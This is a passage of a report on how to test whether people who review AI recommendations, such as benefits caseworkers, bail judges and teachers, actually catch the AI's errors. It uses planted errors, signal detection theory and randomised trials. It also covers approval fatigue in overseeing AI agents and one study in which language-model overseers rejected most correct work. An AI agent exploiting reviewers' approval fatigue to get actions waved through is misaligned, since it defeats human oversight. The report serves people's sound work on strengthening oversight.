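The benefits office could take its planted errors from wrong recommendations that claimants have overturned on appeal. Few of these would be errors that claimants can't recognise or don't contest, so the office should add some that experts find by rechecking a random sample of accepted recommendations. It needs wrong recommendations both to continue payments and to stop them, because a caseworker may be afraid to override one kind but not the other.

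The file must also contain something that reveals the error. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that catching errors depends on how detectable they are, on the overseer's ability, and on whether her interventions work. If the office plants a wrong score based on an income record that caseworkers can't open and they miss it, the fault is in the design of the test, not in their reviewing.

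Buser and colleagues' results give some idea of how many planted errors an office needs. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than luck. About 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. For decisions about an individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average. The number of images needed rose over the four years as more screeners scored above 90% and the test stopped distinguishing between them.

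A caseworker who handles 40 claims a day, one of them with a planted error, would need 100 working days, or about five months, to see 100 planted errors. An assessor testing the office as a whole can pool caseworkers' results and finish much sooner. Even pooled results give only a rough estimate if the sample is small. If caseworkers catch 4 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 42%. If they catch 20 of 100, the range narrows to between 13% and 29%.

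### Testing correct recommendations too

An overseer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. The assessor therefore also needs to know how often the overseer rejects correct recommendations. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes testing only one kind of case as a surprisingly common mistake in research.

Testing an overseer only on errors can make it look nearly perfect even if it also rejects most correct work. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five language models acted as overseers, checking restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The models caught at least 99% of the errors on average. But as the recommendations came with longer accounts of how carefully another AI had checked them, the share of correct recommendations that one model rejected rose from 58% to 96%.

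It is a mistake to test overseers only on correct advice. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues gave 257 medical students diagnoses from an AI. Adding explanations improved the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and reduced it by 4.6 points when the AI was wrong. A hospital that tested the explanations only on correct diagnoses would have concluded that they helped.

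The benefits office can estimate M without planting errors, by having independent experts recheck its caseworkers' overrides. Suppose caseworkers override 290 of 10,000 recommendations and the experts find that 90 of those overrides were mistaken. M is those 90 divided by the number of right recommendations. Most of the 10,000 are right, so M is about 1% even if the office doesn't know the exact number. If caseworkers catch 20% of planted errors, the other 200 overrides imply that the system made about 1,000 errors. That estimate holds only if the planted errors are about as hard to catch as the system's own.

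### Preventing harm and keeping the test honest

A planted error must not cost a real family its income. The office could use invented claimants or altered copies of closed files, and its software should stop any decision on them from taking effect. The office should also keep the planted cases out of its statistics and retraining data. In some jobs even a brief planted error is too dangerous. A nurse might draw blood or start fluids in response to a false sepsis alert before anyone could withdraw it, so a hospital should test its staff in a simulation instead.

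The ICO, a British regulator, suggests such tests in its guidance on auditing AI. *Human review*, part of that guidance, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option for checking that reviewers' input is meaningful.

The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew about the monitoring. They may also have learned to recognise some images, since the airport replaced as few as 10% of them a year. If a caseworker in the benefits office recognises a planted error, she can override it safely, because the office wants her to. A frightened caseworker could therefore pass the test and still accept wrong scores for real claimants. Her supervisor must not be able to recognise the planted cases either, or he will tolerate overrides in them that he would resent in real cases.

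The office can tell its staff that it plants errors, as long as it doesn't reveal which cases contain them. But the announcement may embolden caseworkers, since any override might be the right answer to a test. The assessor should compare overrides on ordinary claims before and after the announcement. If justified overrides double, the test results show only how staff behave when they know they are being tested.

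Planting errors can also make overseers better at finding real ones. People miss more threats when threats are rare, because they become less inclined to report one. Planted images make threats less rare. For the same reason, a test in which a quarter of the recommendations are wrong would probably overstate how well caseworkers catch errors on an ordinary day.

Some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their scores. If the benefits office punished caseworkers for missing planted errors but ignored mistaken overrides, it would give them a new reason to reject correct recommendations.

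### Sensitivity and criterion

An overseer's fear can lower both H and M, and a lack of skill or information can lower H. Signal detection theory helps to separate these effects. Applied to the benefits office, it assumes that each file gives the caseworker an impression of how wrong the recommendation looks. Wrong recommendations look worse on average, but some correct ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. She overrides a recommendation when it looks wrong enough.

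*Sensitivity*, written d′, measures how well she tells wrong recommendations from right ones. Her *criterion*, written c, measures how much evidence of error she demands before overriding. In the notation used here, the formulas that Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give are

d′ = Z(H) − Z(M)

c = −½[Z(H) + Z(M)].

Z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations. Z(50%) is 0, Z(84%) is about 1 and Z(16%) is about −1. A caseworker who overrides 84% of wrong recommendations and 16% of right ones has a sensitivity of about 2 and a criterion of 0. A caseworker who overrides 98% of wrong recommendations and 50% of right ones has almost the same sensitivity, so she is about as good at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, but her criterion of about −1 means she is much readier to override.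 Z has no value at 0% or 100%, so an assessor usually adjusts perfect scores slightly, for example by treating 25 catches out of 25 as 24.5.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using this theory to study how people oversee AI. It counts both inaccurate and unfair recommendations as errors, but an assessor must choose a standard of fairness before measuring how well overseers detect unfairness.

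In these terms, fear of overriding should raise the criterion, while poor training or missing information should lower sensitivity. The effects can be hard to separate in practice. Suppose a caseworker overrides 60% of wrong recommendations and 10.9% of right ones, which gives a sensitivity of 1.48. If she overrides nothing on the half of her days when a harsh supervisor is on duty, her overall rates fall to 30% and about 5.5%, and her sensitivity appears to be only 1.08, although her ability hasn't changed. An assessor should calculate the figures separately for each supervisor, because combined figures may make fear look like incompetence.

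The criterion can also shift without fear. Benk and Miller asked 290 people in Britain whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some of them saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. They needed less evidence to say that a theme was present than people who worked alone, but were no better or worse at telling whether one was. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but were no less prone to the shift. None of the participants had a supervisor to fear, so a high criterion in the benefits office would not by itself prove that caseworkers are afraid.

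### When less fear means more errors

Suppose the system makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 1,000 are wrong. A frightened caseworker overrides 20% of the wrong ones and 1% of the right ones. Her office then makes it safer to disagree. Her ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones stays the same, but she needs less evidence of an error before overriding. She now overrides 60% of the wrong ones and 10.9% of the right ones.

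| | No review | Frightened | Less frightened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 0 | 200 | 600 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 0 | 90 | 981 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | – | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| Criterion (c) | – | 1.58 | 0.49 |
| Errors that remain | 1,000 | 890 | 1,381 |
| Total cost if a missed error costs 5 and a mistaken override costs 1 | 5,000 | 4,090 | 2,981 |

If all errors are equally bad, making the caseworker less afraid does harm. She corrects 400 more wrong recommendations but changes 891 more right ones to wrong, and the office would make fewer errors with no review. With her ability, the best criterion is about 1.48, which would leave 888 errors. When she is frightened, her criterion is already close to that, but she adopted it to protect herself.

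If accepting a wrong recommendation is five times as harmful as a mistaken override, the reduction in fear cuts the total harm by more than a quarter. The best criterion is then about 0.40, close to the less frightened caseworker's. The two caseworkers do equally well when accepting a wrong recommendation is about 2.2 times as harmful as a mistaken override (891 divided by 400), so the office needs at least a rough idea of how harmful each mistake is before it tries to change how often people override.

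Better information would help in either case. If the frightened caseworker's sensitivity rose to 2.5 while her criterion stayed at 1.58, she would still make about 650 mistakes. If a missed error counts five times as much as a needless override, the weighted total would be about 3,170.

The example treats every mistaken override as equally harmful, but wrongly stopping a family's payments does more harm than wrongly paying a fraudster. The office should therefore do both this calculation and the one for the thresholds separately for each kind of recommendation.

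### Professionals who oversaw a biased AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that people can override an AI very often and still pass on its bias. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the hiring and lending experiment that the EDPS cites. The researchers first had 528 people do timed sums and decide how much of a loan to repay. They used the results to train two kinds of AI to predict who would make a good employee or borrower. The "generic" AI took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" AI ignored gender and nationality.

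They then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some got advice from the fair AI, some from the generic AI, and some got none. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

Participants followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, although they had been warned that the generic AI could lead them to discriminate. Without AI, they tended to favour women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. Yet even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, so an inspector who saw how often they rejected its recommendations might think their oversight was vigorous. Most participants would have earned more by always following either AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude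 that the participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

In signal detection terms, the participants seem to have had almost no sensitivity to unfairness, though nobody can calculate their sensitivity because the experiment didn't classify individual recommendations as fair or unfair. The payment scheme may explain part of the result. Participants earned money for picking applicants who performed well and nothing for being fair, and the generic AI was the better predictor of performance. Some may have noticed the bias and followed the advice anyway to earn more.

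In follow-up interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. An office that plants errors can give that feedback by telling caseworkers afterwards which ones they missed.

### Teachers who corrected wrong grades

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether teachers correct a wrong score less fully when they think it came from an AI. According to Silicon Canals, 1,339 teachers in Greece took part. In one version, work worth eight points had a score of five, and the teachers had enough information to see the mistake. In another, the score was too high. Each teacher was told that either a person or an AI had given the score, and then set a new one.

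When the score was too harsh, teachers who thought they were correcting an AI ended up, on average, 22% further from the correct mark than those who thought they were correcting a person. When the score was too generous, the AI label made no detectable difference. Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect to teachers crediting the AI with more ability and responsibility when its score was harsh, but this relies on the same kind of analysis that Ozer and colleagues called fragile.

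A test that used only generous scores would have shown no special deference to AI. The benefits office has a similar reason to plant some assessments that are too generous and some that are too harsh. It could also label the same wrong assessment sometimes as the system's and sometimes as a colleague's. If caseworkers correct it less often when it is labelled as the system's, their reluctance goes beyond an ordinary dislike of contradicting people.

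## Test whether human review changes real outcomes

A caseworker may catch most planted errors and still do claimants little good, because she may introduce as many errors as she corrects. To find out whether her review helps, the office has to compare claimants' outcomes with what would have happened under a different process, such as letting the recommendation take effect without review or having the caseworker decide without seeing it.

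Suppose that in every 1,000 claims the system alone would make 64 errors, caseworkers alone would make 80, and caseworkers who see the system's recommendation make 60. Human review then prevents only four errors per 1,000 claims, and it would prevent none if caseworkers were too afraid to override anything. A claimant who wants to know whether the caseworker protects her needs the number of errors that review prevents, rather than the 20 per 1,000 that the office could truthfully say AI prevents.

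### Ways to make the comparison

Each claim goes through the office once, so nobody can observe the same claimant under both procedures. The office can instead compare groups of claims that are alike except for the review. The designs in this table are ordered from strongest to weakest.

| Design | How the benefits office could use it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Draw lots to decide which claims a caseworker reviews | Too few claims to detect a difference |
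| Natural experiment | Use a rule or accident that sent only some claims for review | Something else may have changed at the same point |
| Comparison of reviewers | Compare caseworkers who receive similar claims from a rota | Some may get harder claims after all |
| Before-and-after records | Compare the year before review began with the year after | Anything else that changed that year |

Drawing lots is the strongest method because nothing about a claim affects which group it joins. With enough claims, both groups have about the same mix of honest people, fraudsters and clerical mistakes, so a large difference in outcomes must come from the review.

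Accidents sometimes come close to such a test. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied a child maltreatment hotline where a software glitch had shown call workers some wrong risk scores. The workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, so they were correcting real errors. This finding is about the workers' decisions and doesn't show that children were safer.

Most offices already have before-and-after records, but they are easy to misread. In 2014 Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, adopted the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for people awaiting trial. The county was replacing another risk score and changing related policies at the same time, so MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* first measured the combined effect of all these changes.

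### Outcomes that nobody observes

Some of the most careful comparisons come from American bail hearings. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home on a promise to return or must first deposit money. A defendant who can't pay stays in jail. The judge has to predict whether the defendant would miss court or commit a crime if released.

If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that lenders face it too, since a bank never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan.

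Missing outcomes can make a study almost useless. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) calculated what share of a city's bail judges did worse than an algorithm. Their answers ranged from 0% to 98% when they assumed first that every jailed defendant would have behaved well if released, and then that every one would have misbehaved.

Bail judges also miss chances to learn, because they can find out the right answer only for the people they release. According to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), people get better at assessing their own accuracy and an AI's if they find out the right answer after each case.

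The benefits office is better placed because tax and employment records may later show which claimants were honest, whether or not their payments stopped. But if the office investigates only the claims it stopped, it will have the same problem, so it should also check a random sample of the claims it paid.

### A randomised trial in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment by lot. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court commissioners who set bail saw the scores and a recommendation in a randomly selected half of hearings, as Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, explain. Researchers could work out the recommendation for the other half too. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used interim data on 1,891 first arrests to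 compare the recommendations with the commissioners' decisions:

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose release on a promise | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| System chose cash bail, commissioner chose release | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| System chose release, commissioner chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Commissioners agreed with the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when they could see it and 69.9% when they couldn't, so on balance it changed about 6 decisions in 100. An inspector who knew only the first figure might overestimate how much they relied on the system. The benefits office could find its own baseline by hiding the score on a random share of claims.

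The trial could also test whether the recommendation improved decisions, despite the missing outcomes. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. In the group with hidden recommendations, commissioners release 600 people who then behave well. In the other group, they release 630 such people. Because defendants were assigned to groups at random, about the same number in each group, N, would behave well if released. Commissioners therefore needlessly demanded cash from N − 600 people in the first group and N − 630 in the second, which is about 30 fewer, whatever N is. The trial can show whether the recommendation changed the number of needless demands, but not how many there were.

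In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in decisions. Danser and colleagues, summarizing the final results, similarly reported that people committed new crimes in 28% of cases with the assessment and 27% without it, with no significant changes in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. Decisions did change, especially for high-risk defendants. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, commissioners released 45% on a promise when they had the assessment and 58% when they didn't. Lawyers on both sides could also see the assessment, so their arguments may account for some of the difference.

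Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The score may have predicted risk poorly in Dane County, and bail may hardly affect behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would have behaved differently under a different bail decision. Before blaming the reviewers, an evaluator should check how much the decision affects the outcome she measures. If it has little effect, courageous and frightened reviewers will get much the same results.

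One of the county's hearings shows why single cases can't settle the question. A man had several pending misdemeanour charges, and the prosecution wanted a $300 cash bond. According to Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail*, the commissioner called it "a close call" and followed the assessment's recommendation to release him. PBS Wisconsin reported that the man came to court two months later but then broke his promise. Nobody knows whether the commissioner would have required the bond without the assessment, or whether the bond would have made the man keep his promise.

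### Kentucky's lenient recommendations

Albright's natural experiment used a Kentucky law of June 2011. Judges could already hear whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. The law recommended no money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk, which meant a score of 13 or less out of 24. It made no recommendation for those who scored 14 or more, and the scoring formula stayed the same.

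Albright used about 131,000 cases to compare defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it. After the law took effect, those just below were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. The gap was already 6.5 points before the law, partly because judges heard these defendants described as "moderate" instead of "high" risk. The recommendation itself accounts for the other 6.2 points, an increase of about 40% on the 16% rate among defendants just above the cut-off.

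That figure is an upper limit because the law also required judges to consider risk levels, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimates that judges had already used them in about 80% of cases, so the 2025 version of her paper puts the recommendation's effect at 30% to 40%. She also looked at people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges could easily see without an algorithm that these defendants were low-risk, yet the share who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

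Albright's explanation is that if a judge follows the recommendation and the defendant commits a crime, some of the blame falls on the legislature. In the terms used for the caseworker, this makes F smaller, so the judge needs stronger evidence before she overrides a recommendation to release. The explanation fits McLaughlin and Spiess's model, in which a recommendation changes what people want as well as what they believe. If recommendations worked only by conveying risk, this one should have had little effect, because most judges already knew the risk level.

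Judges may have become more lenient for reasons other than fear of blame. They may have thought they ought to respect the legislature's wishes, or learned from the law how much jailing the state considered excessive. They also had to give a reason for overriding, although a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough. Albright's direct evidence about blame consists of anecdotes, such as reports of New York judges saying that they released people only because the law forced them to.

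Albright measured bail decisions, which can change without changing how many people are in jail. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms using risk assessments in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates. Both findings can be true if many of the people whom judges newly excused from money bail would otherwise have paid it and been released.

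Elections provide better evidence that scrutiny affects deference. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. The algorithm is unlikely to have deserved more trust for those few weeks. Misconduct before trial hardly changed, so there is little sign that the extra deference made the public safer.

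### Judges who overrode the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues asked whether judges' overrides did any good. They studied 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city where 62 judges received defendants roughly at random within each shift. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate, because a direct comparison of misconduct rates would be unfair to lenient judges, who may release riskier people. If a judge released 80% of her defendants, they compared that group's misconduct rate with the rate they would expect among the 80% whom the algorithm rated safest.

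Some of the people whom the algorithm rated safe were in jail, so the researchers used the most lenient judges to estimate how those people would have behaved if released. If defendants are assigned to judges at random and one judge releases nearly everyone with a low score, her defendants' behaviour shows how other judges' low-scoring defendants would have behaved. The researchers plotted the misconduct rate of each judge's defendants against the judge's release rate and extended the line to the point where a judge would release everyone. They repeated this for different ranges of scores.

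About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, misconduct among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing people at random, though that figure could plausibly be as low as about 40%. The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. The 90% figure is a share of judges, so it doesn't mean that 90% of overrides were mistaken.

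The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, so the city couldn't have identified them by their override rates. Experience didn't predict performance either, though former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. Past performance predicted later performance much better, with a correlation of 0.64 between the first and second halves of the period. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

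The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk people after a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Angelova and colleagues interpret this as an overreaction to a vivid event. Fear of being the next judge in the news could produce the same pattern.

The results depend on how the researchers extended the line, but under a more cautious method, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The results also depend on evaluating bail decisions only by misconduct. That is reasonable in this city, where the law forbids judges from pursuing other aims, but would not suit a benefits office that must also consider hardship.

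Overrides can do better in other settings. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studied parole officers who could override the level of supervision recommended by a risk score. When officers chose closer supervision than the score recommended, fewer parolees reoffended. This is good evidence that the overrides changed outcomes, but weaker evidence of good judgement, because closer supervision might have reduced reoffending no matter whom the officers chose.

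### How many cases a trial needs

Suppose the benefits office randomly assigns 2,000 claims to human review and lets the system decide another 2,000. It finds bad outcomes in 120 of the reviewed claims (6.0%) and 128 of the unreviewed ones (6.4%). Chance could easily produce a gap of eight. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of review runs from an increase in bad outcomes of about 1.1 percentage points to a reduction of about 1.9 points, so the trial could miss a sizeable benefit or harm.

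To plan a better trial, the office can use the standard formula for the number of cases in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates of bad outcomes that the office expects in the two groups. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that if review made no difference, the office would wrongly report one in 5% of trials. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With rates of 6.0% and 6.4%, the calculation is

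n = 7.84 × (0.0564 + 0.0599) / 0.000016 ≈ 57,000.

The office would need about 114,000 claims in all. With 2,000 in each group, it would have only about an 8% chance of detecting the difference. The required number falls quickly as the effect grows. For example, detecting a difference between 6.0% and 6.8% would take about 14,700 claims per group.

A small trial that finds "no significant difference" is poor evidence that review is useless. Before the trial, the office should decide how large a benefit would justify the caseworkers' salaries. Afterward, it should report the result with its confidence interval.

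### When an office may leave claims unreviewed

The law may rule out a trial group whose decisions get no human review. Under the GDPR, a benefits office in the EU could stop someone's payments based on a score alone only if a law authorised it, and the AI Act's oversight rules will eventually apply too. Britain's looser rules leave more room for a trial, except where the decision uses health data, as many benefits decisions do.

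Even a lawful trial could be unethical. It is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether review helps and the office can undo any harm. The office could begin by leaving recommendations to continue payments unreviewed. A mistake there costs the office money but needn't hurt the claimant, as long as the office doesn't demand the money back. Leaving recommendations to stop payments unreviewed is much harder to justify, because a family may miss its rent before anyone notices the error. An outside committee should be able to end the trial early if it is harming claimants.

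If a human must make every decision, the office can still test how the recommendation affects her decisions by randomising whether she sees it, as Dane County did. To estimate what would have happened without her, the office can record the system's recommendation but let only her decision take effect.

Ben-Michael and colleagues used the Dane County data in this way. In the group where the recommendations were hidden from commissioners, commissioners released 195 people from whom the system would have demanded cash, so the researchers could see how those people behaved. Commissioners demanded cash in only 89 cases where the system would have released the person. Because so few of the disagreements had unknown outcomes, the researchers could put useful limits on how well the system would have done alone. They found that it would have made worse decisions than the commissioners, mainly by demanding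 cash from people who would not have offended.

A silent comparison can also need far fewer claims than a trial. If review affects errors only through overrides, the office can ignore every claim on which the caseworker and the system agreed. Suppose caseworkers override 4% of 20,000 recommendations, or 800. Experts recheck those 800 claims without knowing which decision was the system's, and find that 440 overrides were right and 360 were wrong. Review has then prevented 80 more errors than it caused, reducing the total from, say, 1,280 to 1,200, which is the same improvement from 6.4% to 6.0%. About 780 overrides are enough to detect that improvement with 80% power, so the office would need roughly 20,000 claims instead of the 114,000 needed for a trial.

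This works only if the experts can establish the truth, which they can't do for a jailed defendant. It also measures what review achieves now, not what it could achieve if caseworkers were less afraid. A frightened caseworker might override only glaring errors. The experts would find nothing wrong with her overrides, and their sample would not include the errors she noticed but let through.

### When the system decides better

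Someone could use Angelova and colleagues' results to defend fear, because by one measure the city would have been better off if its judges had been too afraid to ever override the algorithm. The algorithm recommended release for about as many defendants as the judges released. If the judges had followed every recommendation, an estimated 13.8% of the people released would have missed court or been arrested again, compared with the 15.9% who did.

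Research in other fields gives this argument some support. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a review of many experiments, found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites an earlier review in which people with AI assistance performed best in only 16 of 53 studies.

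In Dane County, deferring to the system out of the same fear would have made decisions worse. Commissioners who couldn't see the recommendation demanded cash bail in 25.2% of cases, while the system would have recommended it in 36.5%. If they had followed every recommendation, they would have demanded cash from many more people. An organisation therefore can't justify deference by citing a study of somebody else's algorithm.

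Even where the system is better on average, fear of blame is a crude way to benefit from it. Fear would also have kept the 10% of judges whose overrides helped from overriding. The city could have kept more of the benefit by telling most judges to follow the algorithm and leaving discretion to those with good records. But it would have misclassified some of them, because Angelova and colleagues' estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to rely on.

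The public may also want a human to decide even if the algorithm is more accurate. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a talk about the Dane County research, Imai (2025) suggested that we may want to hold someone, rather than something, accountable. That supports having a judge who can disagree with the algorithm, but it is a poor reason to keep one who is too afraid to, because she would take the blame for decisions she didn't feel free to change.

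## Tell fear apart from trust, fatigue and sound reliance

Suppose two benefits offices use the same fraud score, and caseworkers in both override 2% of its recommendations. In one office they are afraid of their supervisor. In the other they believe whatever the score suggests. A promise that nobody will suffer for overriding might help the first office, but it would do nothing for the second, where the caseworkers have no disagreement to voice. An assessor therefore has to find out why overseers agree, and each of these causes should leave a different pattern:

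| Cause of agreement | What overseers privately think once they have seen the recommendation | What happens to overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | They often disagree but officially accept | They rise when nobody can trace an override to a person |
| Excess trust | They seldom disagree, even when the system is wrong | They stay low whether or not anyone can trace them |
| Fatigue | They often have no considered view | They fall as the number of cases and hours grows |
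| Sound reliance | They disagree mostly when the system is wrong | They cluster where the system errs |

The same caseworker may trust the score, fear her supervisor and be tired by late afternoon, so the table is better for estimating how much each cause contributes across an office than for labelling individuals.

An office that knows where its system tends to fail can look for sound reliance in its existing records by checking whether overrides are more common there. Suppose the score is wrong for 2% of ordinary claimants but for 15% of those who share a name with somebody else. Caseworkers who override 1.5% of recommendations in the ordinary group and 12% in the shared-name group are probably using the score sensibly. If they override 1% in both groups, they aren't adjusting for the score's higher error rate in the shared-name group. But overrides can be concentrated in the right group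 even when caseworkers let most errors through. Caseworkers who override 0.2% and 2% let through at least 13 of every 15 errors in the shared-name group. Frightened caseworkers who challenge only the most blatant mistakes would produce the same figures.

### Agreement with nobody to fear

Automation bias can be strong even when a person has strong reasons to resist it. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car crash into an object on the road. Fear of a supervisor is unlikely to explain that. The same column reports that two academics at Wharton business school coined the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's judgement as one's own. A person who does this is not hiding any disagreement with the AI.

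Reviewers may also approve by reflex because repeated requests for approval have worn them down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this decision fatigue and distinguishes it from automation bias. The clearest examples come from AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files or making payments, and ask the user for permission along the way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approval fatigue, in which users who have to approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention to what they are approving. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both regard approval fatigue as a core weakness of asking for approval of each action.

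Mitchell and colleagues propose watching for several signs of it. Review times may fall while the approval rate stays the same, or may not rise when the agent does something more complicated. Reviewers may disagree less over time, or stop asking for more information when the stakes go up. Their position paper draws on earlier research, and most of these signs have other possible explanations. A caseworker gets faster as she learns the job, and a frightened caseworker may also spend little time on a complicated file because she will accept the recommendation anyway.

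To isolate fatigue, the benefits office could shuffle the order of its claims and compare what share of planted errors caseworkers catch at different hours. If they catch 60% in the first two hours and 35% in the last two, harder claims late in the day can't be the reason, because the order was random. The assessor should still check who was supervising, since a harsh supervisor who works only in the afternoons could cause the same decline.

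Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers may reuse the data to evaluate performance. If an office timed its caseworkers to detect fatigue and then cited the timings in their appraisals, the caseworkers would have a new reason to be afraid.

### Record a judgement before the recommendation appears

To find out how often caseworkers disagree with the system, the office has to learn what they think before the system influences them. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own, an effect known as anchoring. They recommend having overseers record their own view first. In the benefits office, the procedure for a random sample of claims would be:

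1. The caseworker reads the file without the score and records whether she would continue or stop the payments.
2. The software shows her the recommendation.
3. She makes the official decision.

The sample should include claims with low fraud scores as well as high ones. If she receives only high-scoring claims, she can guess the recommendation before she opens the file.

Her supervisor must not see the first judgement either. Mitchell and colleagues count the audit trail these records leave as an advantage, but a supervisor could use it to find out who disagrees with the system. A caseworker who feared this would write down whatever she expected the system to recommend, and the office would mistake her fear for agreement.

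An overseer may have good reason to change their mind between the first step and the last, since the score can contain information that the file lacks. In Dane County, commissioners agreed with the recommendation somewhat more often when they could see it, but that trial compared different defendants. Recording an overseer's first judgement shows how their view changes on the same claim.

The exercise can also alter the decisions it is meant to measure. A caseworker who has just recorded a judgement has thought harder about the claim and may want to defend that judgement. The office should therefore have caseworkers decide some claims without recording a judgement first, and compare the override rates. If caseworkers override 2% of recommendations in the usual way and 5% after recording a judgement, the exercise accounts for the extra three percentage points. An office with a fatigue or anchoring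 problem might then want to keep the practice.

### Vary who can see an override

A caseworker who first wanted to continue a claimant's payments and then officially stopped them may have been persuaded or frightened. To tell these apart, the office can vary whether her supervisor can trace an override to her. For each claim in the sample, the software picks one of two rules at random and tells her which applies before she decides. Under the ordinary rule, her supervisor sees her name beside the override. Under the other, he sees only the office's total number of overrides, while an outside auditor keeps the names so that someone is still accountable for each decision.

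Suppose caseworkers initially disagree with the recommendation in 120 of every 1,000 claims. Under the ordinary rule, their supervisor can trace overrides, and they override 20 recommendations and give way on the other 100. When overrides are untraceable, they override 90 and give way on 30. So traceability accounts for 70 of the 100 claims on which they ordinarily give way, and something else accounts for the remaining 30.

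Persuasion could explain the remaining three points, and people are sometimes persuaded for bad reasons. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports on a study of 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals, in which an AI that explained its reasoning could lead people to worse decisions than one that only gave a recommendation. The three points could also come from tiredness, or from a long form that caseworkers must fill in under either rule.

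The seven is also not an exact measure of fear. It will be too low if some caseworkers doubt the promise of anonymity, which is reasonable in an office with only four caseworkers, where the supervisor may recognise somebody's way of arguing. It will be too high if some hold back in front of others for milder reasons, such as not wanting to seem awkward. The office can narrow down the cause by trying more rules about who can trace an override. If caseworkers override 8% of recommendations when only their colleagues can trace the override, and 2% when only their supervisor can, they are holding back because of the supervisor.

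A difference between 2% and 9% is easy to detect. By the standard sample-size formula, about 160 claims under each rule would give the office an 80% chance of finding it, though the office would need more if a few caseworkers handled most of the claims. To have the same chance of detecting a difference between 2% and 3%, it would need about 3,800 claims under each rule.

Anonymity may also make people careless, since nobody can ask them to explain a bad override. The office therefore has to score the accuracy of the decisions as well as count the overrides. In this example the system is wrong about 100 of every 1,000 claims:

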